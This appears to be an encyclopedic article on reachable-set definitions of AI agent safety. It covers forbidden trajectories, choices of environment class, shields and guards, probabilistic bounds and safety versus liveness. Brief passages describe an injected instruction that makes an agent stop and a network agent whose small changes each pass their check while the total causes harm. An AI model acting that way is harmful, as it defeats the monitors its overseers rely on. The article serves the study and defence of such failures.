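# Reachable-set definitions of safety for AI agents

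## The definition: no forbidden trajectory can be reached

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by repeatedly taking in information, including the results of its earlier actions, and acting on it. Many current agents are language models connected to software tools, so the text they produce can delete a file, send an email or pay a bill. Under a reachable-set definition of safety, an agent is safe if it cannot bring about any of a stated set of forbidden outcomes under any of a stated range of circumstances. The idea comes from program verification and from control theory, the mathematics of steering machines such as aircraft. Most work applying it to language-model agents dates from 2025 and 2026.

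The reachable-set definition is only one sense of "safety". *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) finds no single concise definition and sorts those discussed by workshop participants into three groups: definitions about the states a system may enter, about adversaries, and about the people who deal with the system. The reachable-set definition belongs to the first group. It can include adversaries as part of the circumstances, but it includes effects on people only to the extent that someone manages to specify them as forbidden outcomes.

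### Agents, policies and trajectories

An agent's environment is everything outside it, including the file system, the websites it visits, and the people who answer its messages. The environment's state at each moment consists of all the facts that affect what can happen next. The agent rarely sees the whole state. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland et al., 2025) mentions an assistant that observes only text, such as the code of a web page, although the state also includes how much risk its user tolerates.

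At each step, the agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state. A trajectory is the sequence of states, observations and actions that one run produces. The horizon, T, is the number of steps over which a claim has to hold.

A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent picks its next action from what it has seen so far. It may use the entire history and may be random. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) define it as assigning a probability distribution over actions to every finite history. A language model that reads its whole transcript and then names a tool is a policy in this sense. Baheri and Wei (2026) rely on this generality in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*. They treat the model as a controller, the control engineering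 term for whatever picks the next input to a machine, and don't need to know how it works inside.

### The definition in symbols

Let E be the set of admissible environments, the ones a safety claim covers, and let F be the forbidden region, the set of trajectories that must never occur. The reachable set Reach(π, E) contains every trajectory that can occur when the agent follows π in some environment in E. Then

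π is safe for E and F exactly when Reach(π, E) ∩ F = ∅.

An agent is safe under this definition if none of its possible trajectories is forbidden. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) state the equivalent condition that every trace the system can produce must be one that the specification allows.

The compact formula contains several implicit uses of "for all". If F is the set of trajectories that enter a bad state, the formula means that for every environment e in E, every trajectory that can occur when π runs in e, and every step t up to T, the state at step t is not bad.

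"Every environment" means that the definition does not weight the environments in E by how often they occur. If an agent can reach a forbidden trajectory in any one of them, the safety claim is false, even if that environment comes up only once in a decade.

The definition covers "every trajectory" because one environment can produce many different runs. Networks fail, other programs finish sooner or later than expected, and the policy itself may be random. A language model that samples its words at random, without cutting off the unlikely ones, gives every string of text a probability above zero, including one that deletes the database. If a single string can do the damage, no such model is safe on its own under a literal reading of the definition. Either something outside the model has to block the string, or the safety claim has to allow a small probability that the model produces it.

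"Every step" rules out making amends. If the bad state occurs at step 3, a repair at step 5 does not take the trajectory out of F. (Some requirements, such as "every customer eventually gets a reply", have no step at which they visibly fail, and fit this form badly.)

### A file agent in two environments

Take an agent with four actions: read a file, ask the file's owner for permission to delete it, delete it, or stop. F contains every trajectory in which the agent deletes the file without first receiving approval. A run ends when the agent deletes the file or stops.

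In environment A, the owner approves every request. In environment B, the owner may approve a request or leave it unanswered. We can compare two policies that don't include reading the file: "ask, then delete" and "ask, delete only if approved, else stop".

| Policy | Trajectories in A | Trajectories in B |
|---|---|---|
| Ask, then delete | ask, approval, delete | ask, approval, delete; **ask, no answer, delete** |
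| Delete only if approved, else stop | ask, approval, delete | ask, approval, delete; ask, no answer, stop |

Only the trajectory in bold lies in F. With E = {A}, the reachable set of "ask, then delete" has only one member, which is harmless, so the policy is safe. With E = {A, B}, the set also includes the bold trajectory, so the policy is unsafe. "Delete only if approved, else stop" is safe for both choices of E.

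The two policies behave identically in A, so someone who watched them only there could not tell which one would go wrong in B, no matter how many runs they saw.

The example also shows why F contains trajectories rather than just end results. Both "ask, approval, delete" and "ask, no answer, delete" end with the file gone, but only in the first was the deletion approved. *A list of core AI safety problems* recommends judging whole trajectories, including actions, for a similar reason, and suggests that the measure could be as simple as whether a catastrophe occurred. The alternative is to include the relevant history in the state. Baheri and Wei do this in their file-system test environment, where one of the recorded facts is a latch that switches on when the agent issues a destructive command and never switches off. With such a record, "forbidden trajectory" and "trajectory that enters a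 forbidden state" are equivalent, and most of the literature uses states.

### What the form of the definition implies

Enlarging E or F can make the claim harder to satisfy, but never easier. If E′ contains E, then Reach(π, E) is a subset of Reach(π, E′), so a policy that is safe for E′ is also safe for E. Likewise, a policy that avoids every trajectory in F also avoids every trajectory in any subset of F. Anyone can therefore make an unsafe agent count as "safe" by removing from E the environment where it fails, as removing B does for "ask, then delete". The statement that an agent is safe has no content unless E and F are specified.

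If π is safe for E₁ and safe for E₂, it is safe for the two sets together, because the reachable set of the union is the union of the reachable sets. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) applies a definition of the same form to capabilities, calling a set of them safe when its closure, meaning everything those capabilities together make attainable, contains nothing forbidden. Every subset of a safe set is then safe, but the union of two safe sets can be unsafe. For example, an agent that can only read confidential files cannot leak them, and neither can an agent that can only send email, but an agent with both tools can.

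The definition does not include usefulness. A policy that stops immediately is safe for A and B, and so is one that rereads the file until the horizon runs out. Baheri and Wei note that in their own framework, a filter that permits only halting always meets the risk limit, and they call it "safe and useless". *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) instead includes the user's intent in the safety property, so an agent that refuses too much violates it, as does one that oversteps its authority. Its underlying advice to measure task completion and harm avoidance separately is still compatible with the reachable-set approach. A single score for refusing and complying mixes the two up, so a reachability claim needs a figure for completed tasks next to it.

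Stopping is not always safe either. Pandya and colleagues give the example of an agent that refuses to steer a car approaching an obstacle at speed. Whether doing nothing is safe depends on E and F. In the file agent's case, suppose the operator extends F to forbid letting the disk fill up, which sounds reasonable, but the disk will be full before the horizon unless the agent deletes the file. Then in B, when the owner stays silent, deleting the file and leaving it are both forbidden, so no policy is safe for B.

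This definition differs from a bound on average harm. If the owner in B leaves one request in a thousand unanswered, and wrongly losing a file costs $50, "ask, then delete" does an average of five cents of harm per run. Many businesses would accept that, but the definition still rejects the policy. If owners regret half of the deletions they approve, at the same $50, the careful policy does about $25 of harm per run and still passes, because F doesn't include regretted approvals. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, draw a similar contrast between a model whose responses are safe on average and a system that stays within bounds over time. They are concerned with conversations that drift, where each reply looks acceptable but the conversation as a whole does not.

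Safety in this sense is different from having good goals. "Ask, then delete" might come from an agent that only wants to help and takes silence for consent. An agent that wants to wipe the disk is safe if its environment gives it no means of doing so. The definition concerns what can happen, so motives matter only through the actions they lead to.

### Three questions that sound alike

We can ask three different questions about reaching F: whether a particular policy is safe, whether any safe policy exists from the current state, and whether every policy behind a given filter is safe. An argument that settles one can leave the others open. *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis* (Mitchell, 2007) gives a small example in which the sets can be worked out by hand.

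A point moves right at one unit per second. An input moves it up or down at no more than one unit per second. The point starts somewhere in the square where both coordinates are between 0 and 2. The unsafe box spans 2 to 4 horizontally and 7 to 8 vertically.

The first question is whether the point is safe for every input. The forward reachable set contains every position the point can reach from its starting region. In the worst case, the point starts at the top left corner of that region, at height 2, and climbs at full speed. After four seconds it passes under the far edge of the box at height 6, one unit below the box, so it is safe for every input. If the top of the starting region were at height 4 instead of 2, the same climb would enter the box after three seconds, and the system would be unsafe.

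The calculation can also work backward from the box. The backward reachable set contains every position from which some input leads into the box. Along the left edge of the starting region, it covers all heights from 3 to 12. A starting region that ends at height 2 misses this set and one that ends at height 4 overlaps it, so the verdicts are the same as before. Mitchell proves that the two directions always give the same verdict. He also distinguishes the reach set, which holds the positions possible at exactly time t, from the reach tube, which holds those possible at any time up to t. A safety check needs the reach tube because a trajectory can enter the unsafe region and leave it before time t.

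A fixed policy in a range of environments raises the same kind of question. Only the environment can vary, and the analyst assumes the worst case.

A separate question is whether a safe input exists. From the raised starting region one does, because steering down avoids the box. Every input leads to a collision only from the box itself and a small triangle in front of it, where there is no room left to pass above or below. The tip of the triangle is half a unit to the left of the box at height 7.5. A collision is therefore possible from a large region but unavoidable from only a small part of it. Mitchell shows that the backward tube always correctly determines whether a safe input exists, and that the corresponding forward sets give no information about this. The forward sets establish only that each unsafe position can be avoided by some input, and that same input may lead to another unsafe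 position.

The safe set consists of the states outside the unavoidable region, from which some policy can stay out of F for the whole period. Alshiekh and colleagues call it the winning region. In *Recurrent Control Barrier Functions* (2025), the version for an unlimited horizon is called the largest safe control-invariant set, "invariant" because a suitable controller can keep the system inside it forever. The edge of the safe set is usually well short of the harm. In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a car heading for a cliff has to slow down long before anything about it looks abnormal. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of two aircraft that must stay five miles apart, and treats the second as an opponent trying to close the gap. The states to avoid are those from which the opponent succeeds however well the first aircraft flies.

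The definition concerns the existence of a policy, which can react, rather than a fixed plan. Zhang and Fisac (2021), in *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception*, criticise planners that make a car avoid every place a hidden vehicle could reach. This is sufficient for safety, but it makes the driving needlessly timid because it ignores the car's ability to pull back once the other vehicle comes into view. Similarly, no fixed list of actions that includes "delete" is safe for the file agent in B, but a policy that waits for the reply is. The same policy must also work in every admissible environment, without the agent knowing in advance which one it is in.

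A shield, also called a gate or safety filter, is a component between agent and environment that blocks or replaces actions. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a shield that can either give the agent a list of permitted actions before each choice or check the choice afterwards and correct it if necessary. In Baheri and Wei's version, a shield assigns a set of permitted actions to each state, and a policy is admissible if every action it executes is in the set for that state. The safety claim then covers every admissible policy.

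A shield for the file agent could permit "delete" only when an approval is on record and otherwise substitute "stop". With this shield, "ask, then delete" produces the trajectory "ask, no answer, stop" in B, as the careful policy does. A policy that tries to delete at the first step is also safe. Nobody needs to know which policy is running, which makes shields attractive for language-model agents, whose makers replace the underlying model every few months. But safety then depends on the record of approvals being right, the agent having no way around the shield, and the environment responding to an action in the same way whoever issues it.

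A shield that only permits stopping meets the definition too, so a good shield must also avoid interfering with safe behavior. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) calls a gate sound if, whatever the agent proposes, the actions that take effect never form a bad prefix (a finite beginning that no continuation can make compliant). The gate is transparent if it never alters a run that would have complied anyway. Under mild assumptions, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove the strongest version of this for their model, that their shield allows every safe policy and no others.

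If no forbidden trajectory can be reached with the shield in place, then every policy run behind it is safe, so a safe policy exists. But the existence of a safe policy doesn't show that the deployed policy is safe.

### The version with probabilities

For most real agents "can never happen" is more than anyone can establish. The usual weakening keeps the "for all" over environments and relaxes the one over trajectories:

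for every environment e in E, the probability that π, running in e, reaches F within T steps is at most ε.

Each environment now has to supply probabilities, normally through a transition kernel, which gives the probability of each next state for a given current state and action. With finitely many states and a finite horizon, setting ε = 0 gives the strict definition again. For a shield, Baheri and Wei require the largest probability of a forbidden trajectory, over all admissible policies, to be at most ε. Uncertainty about the kernel goes into E. For example, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues let an adversary pick the transition probabilities from a permitted set at every step, and the limit has to hold for every possible choice.

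Suppose B is now a family of environments, in each of which the owner ignores a request with a fixed probability between 0 and 0.1. Safety is judged in the worst environment, where that probability is 0.1, so "ask, then delete" reaches F with probability 0.1. It passes at ε = 0.1 and fails at ε = 0.05. The result doesn't depend on how likely each environment is, so the test still differs from an average over the family.

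The horizon matters at least as much as ε. If one run covers twenty deletion tasks instead of one, and silences are independent, the probability of at least one forbidden deletion is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 0.88. Even if ε is small for a short episode, failure can be nearly certain over a month of use.

### Where the idea comes from

*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) introduced the distinction between safety and liveness properties of programs. A safety property states that "something will not happen", and a liveness property states that something must. This wording is more neutral than the familiar slogan for safety, "bad things don't happen". Lamport's motive was that processes running at once can interleave their steps in too many orders to test exhaustively.

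In Lamport's opening example, one process puts messages into a buffer with room for b of them while another takes messages out. The property to prove is that the number of messages never falls below 0 or rises above b. Lamport proved it without enumerating the runs, by finding a condition that holds at the start and that every possible step preserves. Such a condition is an invariant, meaning that it is true in every state of every possible execution. The same method can show that Reach(π, E) misses F without computing the reachable set. It is enough to find a larger set that contains the starting state, that no step can leave, and that does not overlap F. For the careful file agent, the states that satisfy "if the file is gone, the owner approved first" form such a set. In *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (2024) adds that any safety property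 becomes an invariant once the program has enough extra variables to record the relevant history. Baheri and Wei's latch uses this technique. By Lamport's account, the rigorous definitions came later, for safety in 1984 and for liveness in 1985.

Control theorists derived similar sets from games between a pursuer and an evader, which Isaacs studied in the 1950s. They still compute reachable sets for aircraft and cars as games of this form, with the disturbance as the pursuer. Alshiekh and colleagues applied the shield, which came from verification, to agents that learn by trial and error. Later, Pandya and colleagues applied the control-theoretic safe set to language-model agents, and Baheri and Wei applied the shield to them with a probability bound.

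To claim that a real agent cannot reach a forbidden trajectory, evaluators must first choose the environments and then define the forbidden region. The calculation depends on both and nearly always uses an abstraction, a simplified description such as a short list of true-or-false facts. It should produce a certificate, which is a proof object or bound that others can check under stated assumptions. Evaluators then test for trajectories that the certificate rules out. Finally, they check whether the mathematical model matches the deployed system, because the certificate holds only for the model.

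## Choosing the environments the claim covers

Whether "ask, then delete" counted as safe depended on whether the set of environments E included owners who never reply. For real agents, the usual choices of E range from a single simulator to every environment a computer program could simulate. Widening E covers more of the conditions the agent may meet, but it may leave no policy that is safe in all of them.

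### From one simulator to a set of models

With a single simulator, evaluators can repeat any failure exactly and, if the simulator is small, check every state, but the safety claim then covers only that simulator. The claim may not even carry over to the next version of the agent, as Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) argue in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Suppose a simulator predicts a driving policy's accident probability to within one in a billion. The developers then switch to a policy that has a one in a hundred million chance of making an odd move that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The old policy never caused this confusion, so the simulator may not model it and would then miss a risk ten times its supposed margin of error.

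A somewhat wider choice uses ranges instead of fixed numbers, such as a network delay between 0 and 30 seconds. The claim then holds without anyone knowing the true number, but the policy has to handle the worst value in the range, and someone has to justify the endpoints.

An agent can measure a parameter that stays fixed during a run and adapt to it. An adversary limited to bounded disturbances is harder to handle because it picks a new value at every step. A drone can measure a steady crosswind and lean into it, but it can't do the same with a wind that reverses at the worst moment. Modeling gusts, wear and unpredictable people as bounded disturbances doesn't require assigning probabilities to them.

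A tighter bound on the disturbance gives a larger safe set, but if the true disturbance exceeds the bound, the system may violate the constraints, as *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) explains. The bound may also need to vary by location. *From Space to Time* (2025) criticises earlier learned methods for assuming one bound everywhere and at all times, because a single bound doesn't preserve safety where the disturbances differ by location. In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026), the adversary acts inside a learned world model and shifts the model's predictions within limits calibrated from data.

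If evaluators know something about the probabilities, E can be a set of transition kernels consistent with the data. This gives a robust Markov decision process, in which an imaginary opponent, usually called "nature", picks the kernel. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), a survey, traces the idea to both AI and program verification.

The shape of the set of environments can affect whether an agent counts as safe. Suppose an agent consults two databases, and a stale answer from either leads to a forbidden deletion. The operator knows that the two probabilities of a stale answer add up to 0.1, but not how they divide. If the analysis keeps the sum at 0.1, the worst case puts all of it on one database, and the agent fails with probability 0.1. If the analysis lets each probability vary separately from 0 to 0.1, the worst case is 1 − 0.9², or 0.19. With a limit of 0.15, the agent passes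 the first analysis and fails the second. According to *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026), sets that link the probabilities are less conservative but make the associated problems harder to solve, so analysts have a reason to accept the more pessimistic analysis.

### How a wider class empties the safe set

A car travels at 20 m/s, and its brakes take effect 0.5 seconds after an obstacle appears, so it covers 10 m before it starts to slow down. If the brakes then slow it at b m/s², it needs another 200/b metres to stop. E contains every road surface on which b is at least some minimum value.

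| Minimum braking in E | Stopping distance from 20 m/s | Highest safe speed with 100 m of clear road |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 35 m | 36 m/s |
| 4 m/s² | 60 m | 26 m/s |
| 1 m/s² | 210 m | 14 m/s |
| 0.1 m/s² | 2,010 m | 4 m/s |
| no lower limit | no distance is enough | 0 m/s |

The safe set consists of the combinations of speed and clear distance from which the car can stop in time on every surface in E. Each step down the table only removes combinations. With no lower limit on braking, only a parked car is safe. If E also includes drivers who ram parked cars, nothing is safe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues similarly point out that a car surrounded by traffic can't guarantee that nobody will hit it, and can avoid such situations only by staying in the parking lot. If the safe set is empty, every policy fails, so we can't use it to tell good policies from bad ones.

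Their own proposal, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, restricts E to "reasonable" behavior by other drivers. If two cars travel at the same speed v, and the rear one doesn't accelerate during its reaction time ρ, their formula for the minimum gap reduces to

gap = vρ + v²/2b_rear − v²/2b_front,

where b_rear is the weakest braking the rear car can count on and b_front is the hardest braking it expects from the car in front. At 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s and b_rear = 4, the gap is 35 m if the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². With no limit on b_front, the gap rises to 60 m, as if every car ahead were a wall, and normal traffic becomes impossible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that regulators should set these values. That seems right, because no calculation can determine how much road space a society should give up to guard against an unusually hard stop.

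### All computable environments

The widest class in this literature contains every environment whose probabilities a program can compute. The real world is presumably a member, so nobody who uses this class has to defend a narrower choice. But the class also contains an environment in which the file vanishes at the first step whatever the agent does, and another in which the command "stop" deletes it. If F forbids losing the file, no policy is safe for this class.

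Theorists who study agents across a class of environments have mostly asked for good performance rather than safety. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) calls an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if it plays optimally in the limit in every environment of the class. Optimal here means the best that any policy could still achieve from the agent's current position. Some environments contain traps, which are states with very low reward and no way out. *AIXIjs* (2017) points out that an agent in a trap counts as optimal, because no policy could do better from there.

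Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) show in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or become "incapacitated", meaning that it eventually has no recognizable opportunity left to destroy itself. They assume that no course of action in the true environment brings near-maximal reward forever.

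The proof first shows that the agent must keep repeating every computable course of action for as long as the circumstances for it recur. Suppose the agent has run an unknown program five times and will never run it again. Some computable environment matches the true one exactly, except that a sixth run brings maximal reward forever. The agent would never discover this, so it would fall short of the optimum in that environment, contradicting the assumption that it is optimal in every computable environment. If a repeated course of action has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of survival is at most 37% after 100 attempts and less than 1% after 500. The theorem applies to any event, including the agent wiping a database.

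No deployed agent meets the theorem's conditions. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) notes that no computable policy can be strongly optimal across this whole class. The theorem is still useful to designers because it shows that, if irreversible harm remains possible, no agent can both avoid it and eventually become optimal in every computable environment. The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI, an idealized agent that maximizes expected reward given its beliefs, because AIXI may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk.

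In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) respond by giving up optimality and keeping a very wide class of environments. Their agent ranks its models of the world by how probable it considers them and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability reaches β. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models. A mentor, such as a human, chooses the action instead when the mentor seems likely to do much better or when every option has a worst-case value of zero.

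Let E* be an event that has never happened, such as a catastrophe nobody has thought of. The agent's models include a twin of the true environment in which everything is the same until E* occurs, after which reward is zero forever. No evidence can separate the twin from the truth before E* occurs, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps the twin in its set and sees no value in causing E*. The probability that the agent never causes E* for the first time is at least

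1 − (1 − β)/(c·w),

where w is its initial belief in the true environment and c is the twin's initial belief as a fraction of w. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires β to be at least 0.9999999.

The designers never have to define E*, but the method is intractable in general. It also requires that the true environment be in the class and that the mentor not cause the catastrophe. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, but they give no limit on how long this takes.

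### People and other agents

Users and bystanders are part of the environment, so E has to include some set of things they might do. *Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts* (Leung, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) shows that several rival safety rules for cars fit the same reachability equation and differ largely in their assumptions about driver behaviour. These assumptions range from the other driver doing everything physically possible to cause a crash to both drivers keeping their current speed and steering. Under the second assumption, two cars travelling at 20 m/s count as safe at any following gap, even one metre, whereas the braking formula above required 35 m.

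Data can supply an intermediate assumption. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) derives bounds on the motion of other road users from recorded traffic. A vehicle that assumes these bounds can drive less cautiously than one that assumes the physical worst case, but the bounds can exclude rare maneuvers that are missing from the recordings.

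Fixed bounds suit a chatbot less well, because what users do next depends on what the chatbot has just told them. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, therefore treat the interaction as a game whose state has three parts: the outside world, the person's beliefs and intentions, and the AI system's internal representation of the situation. Because the system can't observe the person's mind, it uses a "predictive action bound", the set of actions the person might take given its internal representation. Designers can include all possible human actions in the bound, or narrow it to exclude, for instance, knowing self-harm. Safety has to hold for every pattern of human behavior within the bound.

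One of their examples is a child who asks a chatbot for help preparing food. If the chatbot says to put a bowl in the microwave, the child may use a metal one. A safer reply specifies a microwave-safe bowl. The bound on the child's behavior determines whether the analysis distinguishes the two replies. If the child might do anything, a metal bowl could end up in the microwave after either reply, so neither counts as safe. If the bound covers only children who follow explicit instructions but may not know that metal is dangerous in a microwave, only the second reply counts as safe. If it covers only children who already know this, both replies count as safe, even though the first could still start a fire.

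Bajcsy and Fisac want safety for any "conceivable" human behavior, but their theorem covers only behavior within the bound. Their position is therefore closer than it sounds to that of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who call worst-case safety unworkable. Bajcsy and Fisac also expect learned models of people to support only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future.

Other AI agents raise a further problem, because each agent is part of the others' environment. A regulator might publish a reference agent and approve every agent that is safe alongside it. Li, Fiaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems*, show that agents approved in this way can still be unsafe together. One of their cases is a line of cars with equal speeds and gaps. The following numbers, for 20 m/s and gaps of 20 m, illustrate the failure:

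| Car | Reaction time | Braking | Distance to stop, including reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.5 s | 5 m/s² | 50 m |
| A | 0.9 s | 5 m/s² | 58 m |
| B | 0.5 s | 6.25 m/s² | 42 m |

When the car in front brakes, the follower must stop within the gap plus the front car's braking distance. This total is 60 m behind the reference car, which is enough for both A and B. Behind B it is only 52 m, which is enough for the reference car but not for A, so A runs into B even though both cars pass every test with the reference car.

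In a simulated warehouse, Li and colleagues compared 256 robots that differed only in when they gave way. Only 38 could work safely and finish on time alongside copies of themselves, and the largest group that could mix freely had five members. Robots that yielded to the left inevitably collided with robots that yielded to the right. A claim that covers "other agents" therefore has to specify which agents, or which convention they follow.

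### Contracts and operating conditions

An assume–guarantee contract states such conditions as assumptions A about the environment and pairs them with guarantees G about the agent. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), an agent satisfies the contract if each of its possible behaviors either meets G or falls outside A. For a customer-service agent, A might require a policy service to supply valid authorization information, and G might require the agent to issue refunds only within the authorized limit. A then defines the admissible environments, and F contains the trajectories that violate G.

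If the policy service supplies the wrong limit, the agent can pay out far too much without breaking the contract, so someone has to establish that A is true. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) asks who takes responsibility for such assumptions and what happens if they fail. In its example, a record that a payment was within budget doesn't establish that the service charged no additional fees.

Engineers of self-driving cars use an operational design domain (ODD). *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) describes it as the conditions under which a system is intended to function safely. Experts traditionally write the ODD early in development. The paper proposes deriving it from data, which can capture dependencies between conditions that experts would struggle to write down. An ODD derived this way still needs to be checked against conditions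 missing from the data.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes extending ODDs to AI systems in general, with users as one category, because most algorithmic assessments ignore the conditions of use. An ODD for the file agent might specify conditions that an auditor could check, such as one named server, owners who reply through the ticket system or not at all, an approval record that nobody else can edit, and runs of at most 200 steps.

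A published standard doesn't necessarily settle which environments a safety claim should cover. IEEE 2846-2022 lists a minimum set of assumptions about how other road users move. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) points out that the standard leaves open how a vehicle's operational design domain should affect these assumptions. Li and colleagues add that the standard doesn't guarantee that conforming vehicles are safe together.

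### Common mistakes and how to notice them

Evaluators can overlook a channel through which the agent and its environment affect each other. For example, a driving model that includes only visible road users can't represent a car emerging from behind a truck. Zhang and Fisac avoid this by including a hidden car that could start anywhere the sensors can't see. For a software agent, the missing channel might be a web page containing instructions, or a second program that edits the same files. If an incident log contains an event that the model can't represent, the model is probably missing a channel. Evaluators can look for the gap earlier by listing everything the agent can read or change and checking that each item is in the model.

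Another mistake is to fit a model of the environment to data from one agent and assume the environment will respond to a different agent in the same way. People may trust a fluent assistant more than a clumsy one, and websites may block some automated visitors and admit others. If the model's predictions get worse after an agent upgrade, even for actions that both versions take, the environment is probably reacting to the agent's identity or style.

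A user model is too narrow if ordinary users keep doing things it excludes. These actions show up in everyday logs, so it doesn't take a disaster to discover the problem. A claim is also suspicious if it fails as soon as one user ignores a warning.

The hardest mistake to notice is choosing a class of environments because it makes the proof work. Much of the theory of agents that learn by trial and error assumes ergodicity, meaning the agent can get from any state to any other. Every mistake is then recoverable, so real danger doesn't exist. Cohen and colleagues compare this assumption with the common one that noise follows a bell curve. Methods that assume a bell curve often fail only slightly on real noise, but methods that assume ergodicity may fail catastrophically.

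Some convenient assumptions err on the side of caution. Letting the two database probabilities vary separately made the calculation easier but enlarged E, so it could only make the verdict too strict. Assuming ergodicity shrinks E by removing exactly the environments where harm is permanent. An assumption is suspect when its justification cites what the theorem needs but no fact about the deployment. For the file agent, a relevant fact might be that a backup can restore every deleted file. If so, the backup belongs in the ODD, and someone should test whether it works.

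## Which harms can be written as forbidden trajectories

After choosing E, evaluators must specify F. Under the definition, F can be any set of trajectories, but some requirements don't fit that form. A violation may never become visible at any particular step, or it may appear only when someone compares several runs or counts how often something happens.

### Safety, liveness and the bad prefix

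For the file agent, "ask, no answer, delete" is a bad prefix. No continuation can make this beginning acceptable, because the approval should have come first. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states (a program that stops repeats its last state forever) and a property as the set of executions it allows. A property P is a safety property if every execution outside P has a bad prefix:

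if σ ∉ P, then there is some i such that σᵢβ ∉ P for every continuation β,

where σᵢ is the first i states of σ. The "bad thing" can be anything, provided that it is irremediable and happens at an identifiable point. One of their examples is a queue that serves a later request before an earlier one.

The violation has to be visible after finitely many steps because a shield or a human monitor only has access to a finite beginning of the run. If every beginning of a forbidden run could still continue into an allowed one, there would never be grounds to intervene.

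No finite trajectory can violate the rule "every payment is eventually confirmed", because the confirmation could still arrive after a million steps without one. Alpern and Schneider call a property a liveness property if every finite beginning has some acceptable continuation. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) checks the tool calls of language-model agents against rules, one of which requires every search to be followed eventually by a citation. It can block a call that breaks an ordering rule, but it has to wait until the run is over to check "eventually" rules. Attackers can exploit this difference. *CaMeLoT* (2026) gives the example of an injected instruction that tells the agent to stop, which can make the user's task fail without violating any security policy.

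Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the agent deletes the file, but only after approval" splits into "no deletion before approval" and "deletion eventually happens". Only the first part has bad prefixes to put in F.

A requirement that something eventually happen can be written as a forbidden trajectory if it has a deadline. If a payment must be confirmed within ten steps, a payment followed by ten steps without confirmation is a bad prefix. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (2026) uses a one-step deadline, under which a robot that enters a coral reef must be out of it at the next step. A finite horizon T works like a deadline of T because every run has a verdict by the end, though possibly far too late to be useful.

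The deadline makes the violation detectable, but not necessarily preventable. If the bank sends the confirmation, a shield at step nine can't make it arrive. The payment was the last decision that could affect the outcome, so the state just after it is outside the safe set unless the bank replies in time in every environment in E.

### Forbidden states and remembered history

A shield can recognize some harms from the current state and the proposed action alone. For example, it can check whether a refund is going to the original payment method by comparing the proposed refund with the order record, without using the conversation history.

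Other harms, like the unapproved deletion, depend on the path. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) points out that ordinary access control doesn't depend on the path so far, so it can't express rules against these harms. Such rules come up often. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested a guard on simulated customer-service tasks. Of the 1,702 calls it stopped, 411 lacked a required earlier event, mostly because the agent acted before authenticating the customer or reading the record.

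Harm can also accumulate through steps that are each harmless. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that allocates capacity on a 5G network and gradually lowers the priority of the emergency services' share. Each change passes its check, but the network then misses its required recovery time. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar failure with a language model on a calendar task, where every disclosure was permitted but the total could exceed what the user had agreed to. The agent exceeded that limit in 22 of 60 runs without a guard, in 20 of 60 with a guard that compared each action with the declared purpose, and in none with a guard that tracked cumulative disclosure.

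Such a guard adds memory to the state, as Baheri and Wei did with their latch for destructive commands. Suppose an agent may send any one recipient at most $500 a day, and it proposes transfers of $300, $150 and $100 to the same person. Each transfer is under the limit. If the state includes a running daily total for each recipient, this person's total goes from $300 to $450 to $550, and F is the set of states in which any total exceeds $500. For "send nothing after the user revokes access", one true-or-false flag is enough.

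This works for every safety rule in the standard temporal logic described below. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that each such rule has a finite automaton (a machine with finitely many internal states) that accepts exactly the rule's bad prefixes. Analysts can run this automaton alongside the environment and forbid every combined state in which the automaton has accepted.

Adding these variables enlarges the state space. If the environment has 1,000 states, the revocation flag doubles that to 2,000. A total in whole dollars, with everything above $500 counted as "over", has 502 possible values, so there are 1,004,000 combined states.

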